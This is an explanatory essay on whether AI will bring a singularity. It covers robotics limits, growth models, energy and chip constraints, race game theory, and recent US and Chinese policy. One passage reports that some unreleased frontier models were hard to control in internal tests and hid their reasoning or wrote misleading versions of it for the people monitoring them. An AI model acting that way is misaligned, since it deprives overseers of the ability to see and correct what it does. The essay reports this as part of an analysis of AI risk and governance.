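Brooks says many readers found him very pessimistic in 2018, but that he has turned out to be a little too optimistic. His record is less impressive than that suggests, because a prediction that something won't happen before 2026 is correct no matter how late it happens. But his record is still useful evidence against anyone who expected these robots by now.

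He has since predicted that the dexterity of robots in practical use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though it may improve markedly. He thinks companies are collecting the wrong data and training robots to learn the wrong thing. They rely heavily on images, but handling objects depends on force, weight and touch, and people routinely pick up things they can't see.

Brooks also lists practical problems with humanoid robots. Their batteries last minutes, they can't get up after a fall, and they are unsafe to stand near when they walk. Lighter robots do less damage if they fall on someone, but they are too weak to help a frail person out of bed. Some people building humanoids largely agree with him. He quotes Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics, who said his company was still trying to figure out how to make a humanoid that does useful work. Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave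 Robotics compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer.

Brooks has a commercial interest, since his current company makes wheeled robots. His assessment is also eleven months old, and one convincing product could overturn several items on his list. But he expects robots to succeed in other forms. Suction grippers have become much better at picking goods out of jumbled piles, and he thinks specialised machines for fruit, clothing or elder care could create enormous markets. If he is right, automation will spread through the physical economy one job at a time, because engineers will have to design a different machine for each job.

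Factories have used specialised robots for decades. They installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. That brought the number in use to about 4.7 million, 9 per cent more than a year earlier but still fewer than one for every 700 workers in the world.

### The tasks that remain

On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm what to do. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and waiting taxis blocked junctions. The staff were the bottleneck, the slow input that limits a process however fast the other inputs become. Better driving software would not have helped while the cars still had to wait for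 a reply.

The same thing can happen to an entire economy. Suppose a hundred people make a product that requires ten tasks, with ten people on each. Machines then take over nine of the tasks at no cost. If the ninety displaced workers all move to the tenth task, a hundred people do what ten used to do, and output can rise at most tenfold. If none of them can do that task, output does not rise at all.

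| Share of tasks automated | Output if all displaced workers move | Output if half of them move | Output if none move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.5 times | unchanged |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.5 times | unchanged |
| 99% | 100 times | 50.5 times | unchanged |

Tenfold growth would still be a large change. At 2 per cent a year, it takes about 116 years. If automation produced it in ten years, the economy would grow by 26 per cent a year over that period, but growth would then slow unless machines took over the tenth task too. The tenfold limit assumes that every task is necessary. If customers could do without the tenth task, or accept a cheaper substitute, output could rise further.

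Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) makes a similar argument with the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer developed partly in response to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In that model, the most fragile or least replaceable part limits a complicated process. The post considers how much the American economy would expand if software, now about 2 per cent of it, became free. If people used the same software as before, they would save only that 2 per cent. But they would also find new uses for it, so the gain would be larger, perhaps much larger if it could do a lawyer's or an engineer's job. The 2 per cent is a poor guide to what AI could add, but the other 98 per cent would still limit growth wherever it depends on work that software can't do.

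### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looked in economic statistics for signs of a singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 per cent a year. He argued that whether one happens depends on how easily information can replace other goods and other inputs to production. People "cannot eat the electronic output" of their phones, as he put it, and production needs labour, energy and materials as well as computing.

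If the elasticity of substitution between computing and these other inputs is below 1, improvements in computing eventually stop mattering because the other inputs hold production back. If it is above 1, firms shift towards the input that is improving fastest. The economy produces that input, so growth keeps accelerating. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25, and capital (machines, buildings and software) that becomes 10 per cent more productive every year. Growth remained moderate for decades, then became extremely fast after about 70 years. Workers' share of income shrank almost to nothing, but total income grew so fast that wages were rising by 200 per cent a year by year 80.

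He then tested six signs that the American economy was on such a path. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates three of them monthly in *Tracking the economic singularity*, alongside nine others that are either its own or more detailed versions of his. The table shows the lab's ratings from 1 July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating |
|---|---|---|
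| Capital replaces labour easily | ambiguous | not tracked |
| Productivity grows faster and faster | negative | neutral |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | positive | strong evidence |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | negative | not tracked |
| Information makes up a rising share of capital | positive | mild to strong, on three measures |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | negative | not tracked |

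Even the two positive results suggested that any singularity was far off. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when about 80 per cent of income goes to capital. If capital's share kept rising at the pace seen since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100. Hanson wrote in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that the data rejected four of the six predictions. That slightly overstates the case, because Nordhaus called one of the four ambiguous.

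Nordhaus also used data on 89 categories of American spending since 1929 to test whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods with rapidly falling prices. They were shifting it very slightly away from those goods, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Stanford rates two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, including growth in output and productivity. Six mild or strong ratings are more than the two or three expected by chance, but the lab compares recent values with the 2010 level, so anything that has risen steadily since then counts in favour of a transformation. Both strong indicators were already rising long before ChatGPT. The lab itself sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

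Its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, was more enthusiastic in February, when Fortune (2026) quoted him on a "productivity revival". An economist at Capital Economics noted in the same article that output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell. The two views are compatible, since one industry can grow quickly without much effect on national figures.

All of these tests lag behind events. An intelligence explosion inside a laboratory could run for months before it affected national output, so the neutral ratings are weak evidence about 2028. They are much stronger evidence that a singularity in Nordhaus's sense has not yet begun.

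The condition he considered crucial may also be unnecessary. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which output generates data, and the data makes machines more productive, which raises output again. In the model, growth becomes infinite in finite time even if capital and labour are initially poor substitutes, because the machines eventually become good enough to take over the tasks. This result holds only if machines can do every essential task at some price, and Brooks's objections suggest that this is still untrue of much physical work.

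### How much cheaper computing can add

In his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, the economist John Quiggin argued that people whose lives revolve around computers experience very rapid progress, but that technology elsewhere had slowed to a crawl. He had been waiting six weeks for the book to reach him in Australia by sea, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited, while he could have downloaded shelves of other books in minutes. He reposted the review in October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) because he thought it already contained the analysis that the current debate needed.

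Quiggin's main argument is about the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly purchases respond to a lower price. At an elasticity of exactly 1, halving the price doubles the amount people buy, and they spend as much as before. Suppose they start by spending $100:

| Elasticity of demand | Spending when the price falls to a quarter | Spending when it falls to a sixteenth |
|---|---|---|
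| 0.5 | $50 | $25 |
| 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 1.5 | $200 | $400 |

If the elasticity is below 1, computing becomes a smaller part of the economy as it gets cheaper, so further progress adds less to growth. If it is above 1, computing becomes a larger part, and the whole economy's growth rate gradually approaches that of computing. Quiggin (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, gave communications as an example. Technical progress there ran at 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades, then jumped to 70 per cent around 1990 for anything that engineers could digitise. A sector growing by 70 per cent a year adds 3.5 percentage points to growth if it makes up 5 per cent of the economy, and 35 points if it makes up half.

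Quiggin (2026) returned to the subject in November and inferred from information technology's roughly constant share of the economy that the elasticity had been close to 1 for decades. If superintelligent agents arrive, he expects AI to grow fast enough to take over the economy. Otherwise, AI may transform a few fields such as coding and mathematics but leave most others largely unchanged, and investors would lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He finds the second outcome a little more plausible at the moment but says no one can tell for sure.

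The elasticity depends on what computers can do. A computer that can run a warehouse will attract buyers who wouldn't pay for a faster spreadsheet. Stanford's indicators show software making up a growing share of business assets, which is a hint that the elasticity is somewhat above 1. So Quiggin's argument is best read as a warning against deducing growth from falling prices, which Kurzweil's trend lines encourage, and not as proof that the old elasticity will persist.

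### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, think the physical economy could have an explosion of its own. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, describes it in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. *The industrial explosion* estimates that this would raise physical output about tenfold. Each manual worker would become about twice as productive, better-run organisations would produce about three times as much, and the number of manual workers would double as people left office jobs. The threefold gain from better management is probably the most doubtful of these figures, because even a well-run building site has to wait for concrete to set. But this stage needs no dexterous robots, so Brooks's objections mostly don't apply to it.

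In the second stage, robots take over the manual work, including building more robots. Davidson and Hadshar measure the speed of this stage by how long the number of robots takes to double. Suppose that making one robot, along with its share of the factories and mines, takes 8,000 hours of robot labour. A robot working almost around the clock puts in about 8,000 hours a year, so the population could roughly double every year if most robots worked on making others. Davidson and Hadshar estimate an initial doubling time of about a year, given current physical technology and AI that can do all the thinking. Better designs would then shorten the doubling time.

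The third stage involves nanotechnology, tiny machines that assemble products atom by atom. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week and how natural resources would limit such growth. At that rate, a million machines would outnumber people in about three months. This stage is by far the most speculative, since nobody has built anything like these machines.

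Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to start after an intelligence explosion and to run more slowly. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, a newsletter version of the note, explains that AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robot technology may take one to four years. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI model at once, but would need years to build millions of robots.

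Even the first doubling time would be extraordinarily short by past standards. At the growth rate of 2024, the world's stock of industrial robots doubles about every eight years. The total number of launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38 per cent a year for eight years, a rate Brooks considers very high for any complex technology. At that rate the total doubled in a little over two years, but this was one product from one company. Robots that make robots would also need mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations to grow as fast.

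A remaining need for human work would not necessarily stop the process early. If every robot still required ten hours of it, ten million people working 2,000 hours a year could complete two billion robots annually, and robots would have transformed the economy before the supply of workers limited production. The limit therefore depends on how much human work each robot needs and how many people can do it. A step that only a few hundred specialists understand would slow production much sooner.

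One of Stanford's indicators comes close to measuring this. It estimates how much of each dollar spent on a product ultimately goes to the owners of capital, and how much to workers, across the whole supply chain. A capital share of 100 per cent would mean that machines could reproduce themselves without paid labour. For electronics, the capital share is flat or falling slightly, so production has not yet begun to move towards that point.

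### Chips, electricity and construction

The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. If chips become twice as energy-efficient every two years, the electricity they use still grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. If AI now uses half a per cent of the world's electricity, then in a little over six years it would need all the electricity the world uses today.

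So either the trend must slow down or the power supply must grow much faster. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that all data centres together used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use twice that share by 2030. Stanford found that by July 2026 electricity generation in the United States was growing only slightly faster than before, and total energy consumption there was growing at about its usual rate.

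There are signs that power is already scarce. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 16, 2026* (2026), a newsletter with an excitable tone, reports that buyers were taking engines off private jets to power data centres. It also reports that NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin systems produce up to ten times as much AI output per megawatt as the previous generation. If every chip improved tenfold overnight, the six years in the example would become about nine.

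Nordhaus was less worried about energy. By 2017 a desktop computer used about ten trillion times less energy per calculation than ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. He concluded that miniaturisation could overcome physical limits on growth. It has done so in computing for 70 years, but steel and housing can't be shrunk to anything like the same degree.

Construction takes time as well. The chip maker TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024. If METR's time horizon went on doubling every 3.6 months, it would double about fifteen times over a period that long. AI could speed up the design and the paperwork, and robots might eventually speed up the building. For now, the AI boom still depends heavily on human workers to build data centres, which has created extra construction jobs.

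*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) treats such limits formally. If firms can borrow only up to a fixed multiple of what they own and have to pay interest, their capital can grow exponentially but no faster in the long run. Computing also can't grow faster than chip factories and power supply indefinitely. These results follow almost directly from the assumptions, but they involve quantities that investors and governments can observe. If the growth rate of factory and power capacity began to rise, an important obstacle to runaway growth would be weakening. But steady exponential growth could still transform the world if the rate were high enough.

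### How much growth economists expect

Economists who expect AI to keep advancing rapidly still disagree with people at AI companies about growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a baseline. They recommend estimating how much richer the world will be by a given date and calculating the growth rate from that.

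The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) reports three scenarios from Anthropic, ranging from "modest" to "extreme". The economist Diane Coyle compares the extreme one to China's rise over a quarter of a century, though China's growth averaged closer to 10 per cent than 15. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from investment that long-run growth will average about 7 per cent, with substantial risk, but the accuracy of that estimate depends on the investors' judgement.

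| Growth per year | Where the figure comes from | Size of the economy after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | Anthropic's modest scenario | 1.4 times |
| 4–5% | Moll and Imas's baseline | about 2 times |
| 5.4% | Anthropic's substantial scenario | 2.2 times |
| 7% | Wachter and Wachter | 2.8 times |
| 15.4% | Anthropic's extreme scenario | 8.6 times |
| 30% | the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner | 51 times |
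| 100% | Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, as Moll and Imas read him | about 33,000 times |

Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory permits even the highest of these rates. They argue that double-digit growth requires five things at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued heavy spending on what machines produce, buyers for the output and firms willing to invest, no ruinous AI-driven cyberattacks, and AI that automates research. The second condition might fail because, as automated goods get cheaper, people may spend more of their money on things that stay scarce, such as land or the attention of a human nurse. Growth would then depend on those things. If each condition had a 70 per cent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 17 per cent. They probably aren't independent, since AI good enough to automate research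 would also help to automate everything else.

The two economists have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They could win the bet and still be badly wrong about their baseline, since growth of 12 per cent would be more than double it. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. For that longer period, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of twelve arguments about explosive growth (roughly ten times today's rate). Erdil and Besiroglu give AI about an even chance of causing such growth by the end of the century.

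## Whether people could choose to stop

Even if AI could speed up its own development and robots could do the physical work, people might choose to prevent both. Someone who calls a singularity inevitable must believe that people won't make that choice, or that a singularity would happen even if they did.

Vinge held the second view. He thought progress would continue even if every government were "in deadly fear" of the outcome, because a country that banned an advance would only hand it to a competitor. He also thought that built-in safety rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design.

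### A race with payoffs

Suppose two rival countries each decide whether to develop superintelligence. If neither does, the present world continues, which is worth 50 to each. If one develops it first, the result is worth 100 to the winner and 10 to the loser. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. A country that develops superintelligence alone has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and the chance is 30 per cent if both countries race and cut corners. If control is lost, both get nothing. The first row of the table gives the average result for one country, and each of the other rows changes one assumption. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

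| Assumption | Both hold off | Only this country races | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 50 | 90 | 9 | 38.5 |
| The risk is 60% with one racer and 80% with two | 50 | 40 | 4 | 11 |
| The winner gets only 55 and the loser 45 | 50 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 35 |

In the first row, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held off. This is the situation Vinge had in mind. In the third row, each does better by holding off, whatever the other does, because a small lead isn't worth the risk.

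The second row describes Vinge's frightened governments. Neither would race if the other held back, but a country that expects its rival to race will race too, since 11 is better than 4. Fear alone doesn't guarantee restraint, but Vinge was wrong to think that it changes nothing, because it would be enough if each side could trust the other.

Better monitoring could produce restraint even in the first row. Suppose each country holds off but, if it discovered that the other had started, would join the race in time to have an even chance of winning. A country that cheated would get 90 if undetected and 38.5 if caught, so cheating is the better choice only when the chance of detection is below about 78 per cent. Restraint fails in the first row because the rivals can't check on each other, the winner gains a great deal, and both consider the risk small.

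Vinge's argument is also hard to reconcile with his belief that nobody could confine a superintelligent machine or use it as a "tool". If that belief is right, building one first would give a country no advantage. He could reply that countries compete for the next advance, not the final one, and that each advance is useful until one gets out of control. This is a better argument than the one he gave, but it works only if nobody recognises the dangerous advance in time.

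### A permanent halt and a temporary one

Bostrom considers relinquishment, a deliberate decision not to develop a technology that could be developed, as one of several possible causes of a permanent plateau. He thinks this explanation faces four hurdles:

1. Enough people would have to become unwilling to continue, against what now looks like an inexorable process of research.
2. Their decision would have to bind every country and leave no underground movement able to carry on.
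3. It would have to last for tens of thousands of years or longer.
4. Whatever made all this possible must not itself transform the human condition, as mind control or intensive worldwide surveillance might.

Preventing a singularity is a little easier than staying on a plateau. A civilisation under total surveillance could prevent an intelligence explosion even if it no longer lived in what Bostrom calls a human condition, which a plateau requires. It could also allow most other research to continue.

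Delaying a singularity is far easier than banning it permanently. For a ban to have even odds of lasting 10,000 years, its chance of collapsing in any one year must be no more than about one in 14,000. For even odds of lasting 20 years, that chance can be as high as about one in 29. A delay also needs to bind only the countries and companies close to building the technology, whereas a permanent ban must bind everyone who might ever get close. If people can delay a singularity by 20 years, then its coming soon is not inevitable, although it might still come eventually.

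### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't un-invent a technology. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity,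 or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom illustrates the problem with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a bomb had required only glass, metal and a battery, Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed physics departments, some of the dismissed students would have worked out the reason. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. He considers it lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

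The hypothesis gives people a strong reason not to build superintelligence if it might be a black ball, but the conditions that make the world vulnerable also make it hard for people to hold back. Bostrom's general remedies are policing that can intercept any individual or small group, and global governance that can bind states. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. A world with those powers could also enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence.

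Bostrom calls relinquishing technology in general "exceedingly unpromising", but he supports limited curbs. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because it might make bombs easier to build. He would also slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. He argues that this delay makes sense even if the completion conjecture is true and people are bound to develop every possible technology, because they might still develop the protection first.

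Building the best AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so it is more like building a real bomb than the one Szilard imagined. But the computing needed for a given result is falling. If it falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, as it has for matching GPT-2, a system that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 1,000 in five years. Governments that relied on limiting chips would have to keep lowering the limit, or restrict research on algorithms as well.

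### Where restraint has held and where it has broken

Nuclear weapons provide evidence for both sides of the question. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a Nazi bomb, but they kept working after Germany's defeat. After the war, many of them wanted international control of atomic energy, but the decision was no longer theirs. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after Hiroshima, with help from spies, and Bostrom reports that without the spies it would have needed only another year or two. At the peak of the Cold War there were 70,000 warheads. Each country expected the other to build, as in the first row of the table.

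Efforts to stop the spread of these weapons have gone much better. Only nine states have them, and no terrorist group is believed to have ever had one. Treaties helped, and so did American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own. Enrichment plants are also large, expensive and fairly easy for inspectors to monitor. But limiting the weapons to nine states counts as a success only because each additional owner adds to the danger. With superintelligence, a single builder could be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

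The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and a 1972 convention banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then secretly expanded a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Cheating was easy to hide because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Most other signatories seem to have complied, probably in part because germs are unreliable weapons.

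The restraint on human cloning has held. After Scottish scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people, though the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005. Nobody has produced a verified human clone. The technical obstacles are probably no longer overwhelming, since Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but there is little temptation to try. A cloned child would give a country no military or economic advantage, and Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, a failure rate that few doctors would accept for human pregnancies.

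Cloning is a counterexample to the idea that people soon do whatever they can do, but it is a poor guide to AI because AI is worth a great deal to the companies and armies that have it. The Soviet case is a closer comparison, and it suggests that an agreement on AI would need inspections. AI might be easier to inspect than germs as long as the most advanced systems need enormous data centres.

### Threatened workers and worried voters

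In *The Lights in the Tunnel*, Ford predicted that job losses would lead to a general "war on technology", in which workers in almost every occupation, including technical ones, would press governments to restrict automation. People who had never belonged to a union might join one. He expected strikes, economic disruption and "somewhat slowed technical progress", but he did not expect progress to halt.

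That modest forecast seems about right. A union can keep machines out of a port or an office, but it has no power over a laboratory in another country. Its main effect on a singularity would probably be financial, because limits on replacing workers would reduce sales of the AI that replaces them.

AI has not yet eliminated enough jobs to provoke the war Ford described, but voters are already uneasy. Hashim, Irwin and Celia Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a poll by their publication, *Transformer*, found that voters want the next American president to support an AI slowdown. A candidate could win votes by promising one. But people who want slower progress may disagree about which research to restrict, and very few may want to give up AI permanently.

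Martin Ford also doubted that politics could keep up with technology. Congress failed to reform American health care in 1993 and was still debating it in 2009. In that time, the internet went from almost unknown to part of daily life. He concluded that a race between technology and political reform was "no race at all". Congress did pass a health care law in 2010, 17 years after the failed attempt.

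### What Washington has done

The American government has already forced a company to withdraw its best AI. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the models' vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. The government lifted the controls after the company agreed to more safeguards, and Fable 5 was available again from 1 July (Addington, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*).

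Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the order achieved little because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and stayed on sale. In a British government test, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Cody writes that a trained model is a file that someone can send abroad in seconds, and he compares the order to American controls on encryption in the 1990s, which the government relaxed once it became clear that nobody could contain published mathematics.

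OpenAI gained from Anthropic's loss, much as Vinge would have predicted, but the government could have sent OpenAI the same letter. The comparison with encryption also fits models that anyone can download better than it fits Fable 5, which ran on computers under Anthropic's control and stayed off for nearly three weeks. The order showed that a government can switch off a leading model very quickly, but it can hardly have delayed a singularity, since it restricted who could use two finished models and did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones.

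The administration also adopted a wider framework for AI models under an executive order issued the same month, but had not published it by October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. A licensing requirement can delay the sale of a model, but the company may still be able to use the model for its own research while it waits.

Congress has moved more slowly, even though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown in September and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three proposals before the Senate that week. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence outright, John Kennedy wanted developers to build in a way to shut down their systems, and Josh Hawley had a bill on national security, civil liberties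 and jobs. Senators from both parties expected none of them to advance. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Democrat. In the House, 11 AI bills had passed committee over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full chamber, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

By 4 December there were three more detailed bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

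- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use. Officials could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight.

Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with AI that improves AI. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. The act could therefore delay an intelligence explosion in the United States, but most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will become 32 times as long in that period. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, so the delay matters less if the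 secretary is willing to use that power. The bill has one Republican supporter. Neither the bill nor Sanders's ban could prevent a singularity on its own, because American law doesn't bind laboratories in other countries.

Support from the companies may also be weaker than their leaders' statements suggest. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. He thinks the draft is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. His criticism is a reason to judge the companies by the laws they support. It doesn't prove that Amodei was bluffing, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still resist rules that would cost it money.

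### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Keeping people involved in military decisions would not slow AI research. The talks could delay a singularity only if they led to limits on development that each country could check, and neither government has announced such limits.

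A few days before the meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that an intelligence explosion could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not call for a slowdown, and some people may read it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. But if Chinese leaders share this fear, the race looks more like the second row of the table than the first, and an agreement becomes possible if each side can verify the other's actions.

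Other evidence from China is less encouraging. According to jacquesthibs, the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

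*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) rejects "inevitability rhetoric", the claim that if Silicon Valley doesn't build superintelligence, someone else, probably China, will. Thorbecke thinks both countries should slow down and let their companies and researchers share safety information directly. But she reports that Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back, and that Eric Xu of Huawei said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the risks that Americans were debating. If it isn't, American companies could pause until China catches up, but a longer pause would require China's agreement.

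Tracking chips is the most promising way to verify such an agreement. Cody is sceptical of controls on software but accepts that restrictions on chip-making equipment have slowed China's progress in computing, because chips are physical and few companies make them. Inspectors could count chips much more easily than they could search for a new algorithm.

### Inside the companies

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the strongest models, which have been hard or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want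 the companies to stop training new models.

Staff at the companies have also debated keeping future models for internal use only. That would do little to delay an intelligence explosion, which would begin inside a laboratory. It might slow the research, because a company that sells less has less money for computing. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped training models, it would cause a real delay, especially if both stopped together, but their competitors could continue. So far, both companies have done much less. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic says it delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and that it may slow down or hold back even if this harms its own interests.

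Employees can slow research by refusing to do it, without waiting for a law. Several signatories of the September warning about an intelligence explosion work at these companies. But employees may lose this power if AI takes over most of the research, because the companies will then depend less on them.

### The case against stopping

The most direct drawback of stopping is losing whatever AI would have provided. Cody says that American security teams lost one of their most capable tools during the June shutdown. An Anthropic project had already used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in critical software. Attackers, meanwhile, could keep using other companies' models. More people could die during a longer halt if AI would have led to cures. A complete and permanent end to technological development would meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe.

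Stopping has dangers too. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of responses to his essay, believed that a singularity was highly likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". The contributor argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that humanity needed rapid growth in wisdom to survive. That may be a good reason to want superintelligence, if it would be wise, but it isn't evidence that a singularity will happen.

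A permanent ban might also require extensive surveillance, and whoever controlled it could use it against political opponents. A pause of a few years would require much less surveillance while the most advanced AI still depends on large data centres, because inspectors could monitor those instead of people's homes.

Another objection is that a pause could make later progress more sudden. If the world's AI computing power kept growing at its recent pace during a two-year ban on training, developers would have about 11 times as much of it when the ban ended, and might make several years of progress very quickly. But companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them, and governments could limit chips as well as training.

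The most careful companies are the most likely to join a voluntary pause. The others would catch up and might take the lead, so the first superintelligence could come from people who worry less about controlling it. Governments could avoid this by making the pause compulsory for every company with enough chips to compete, but the United States and China would both have to take part.
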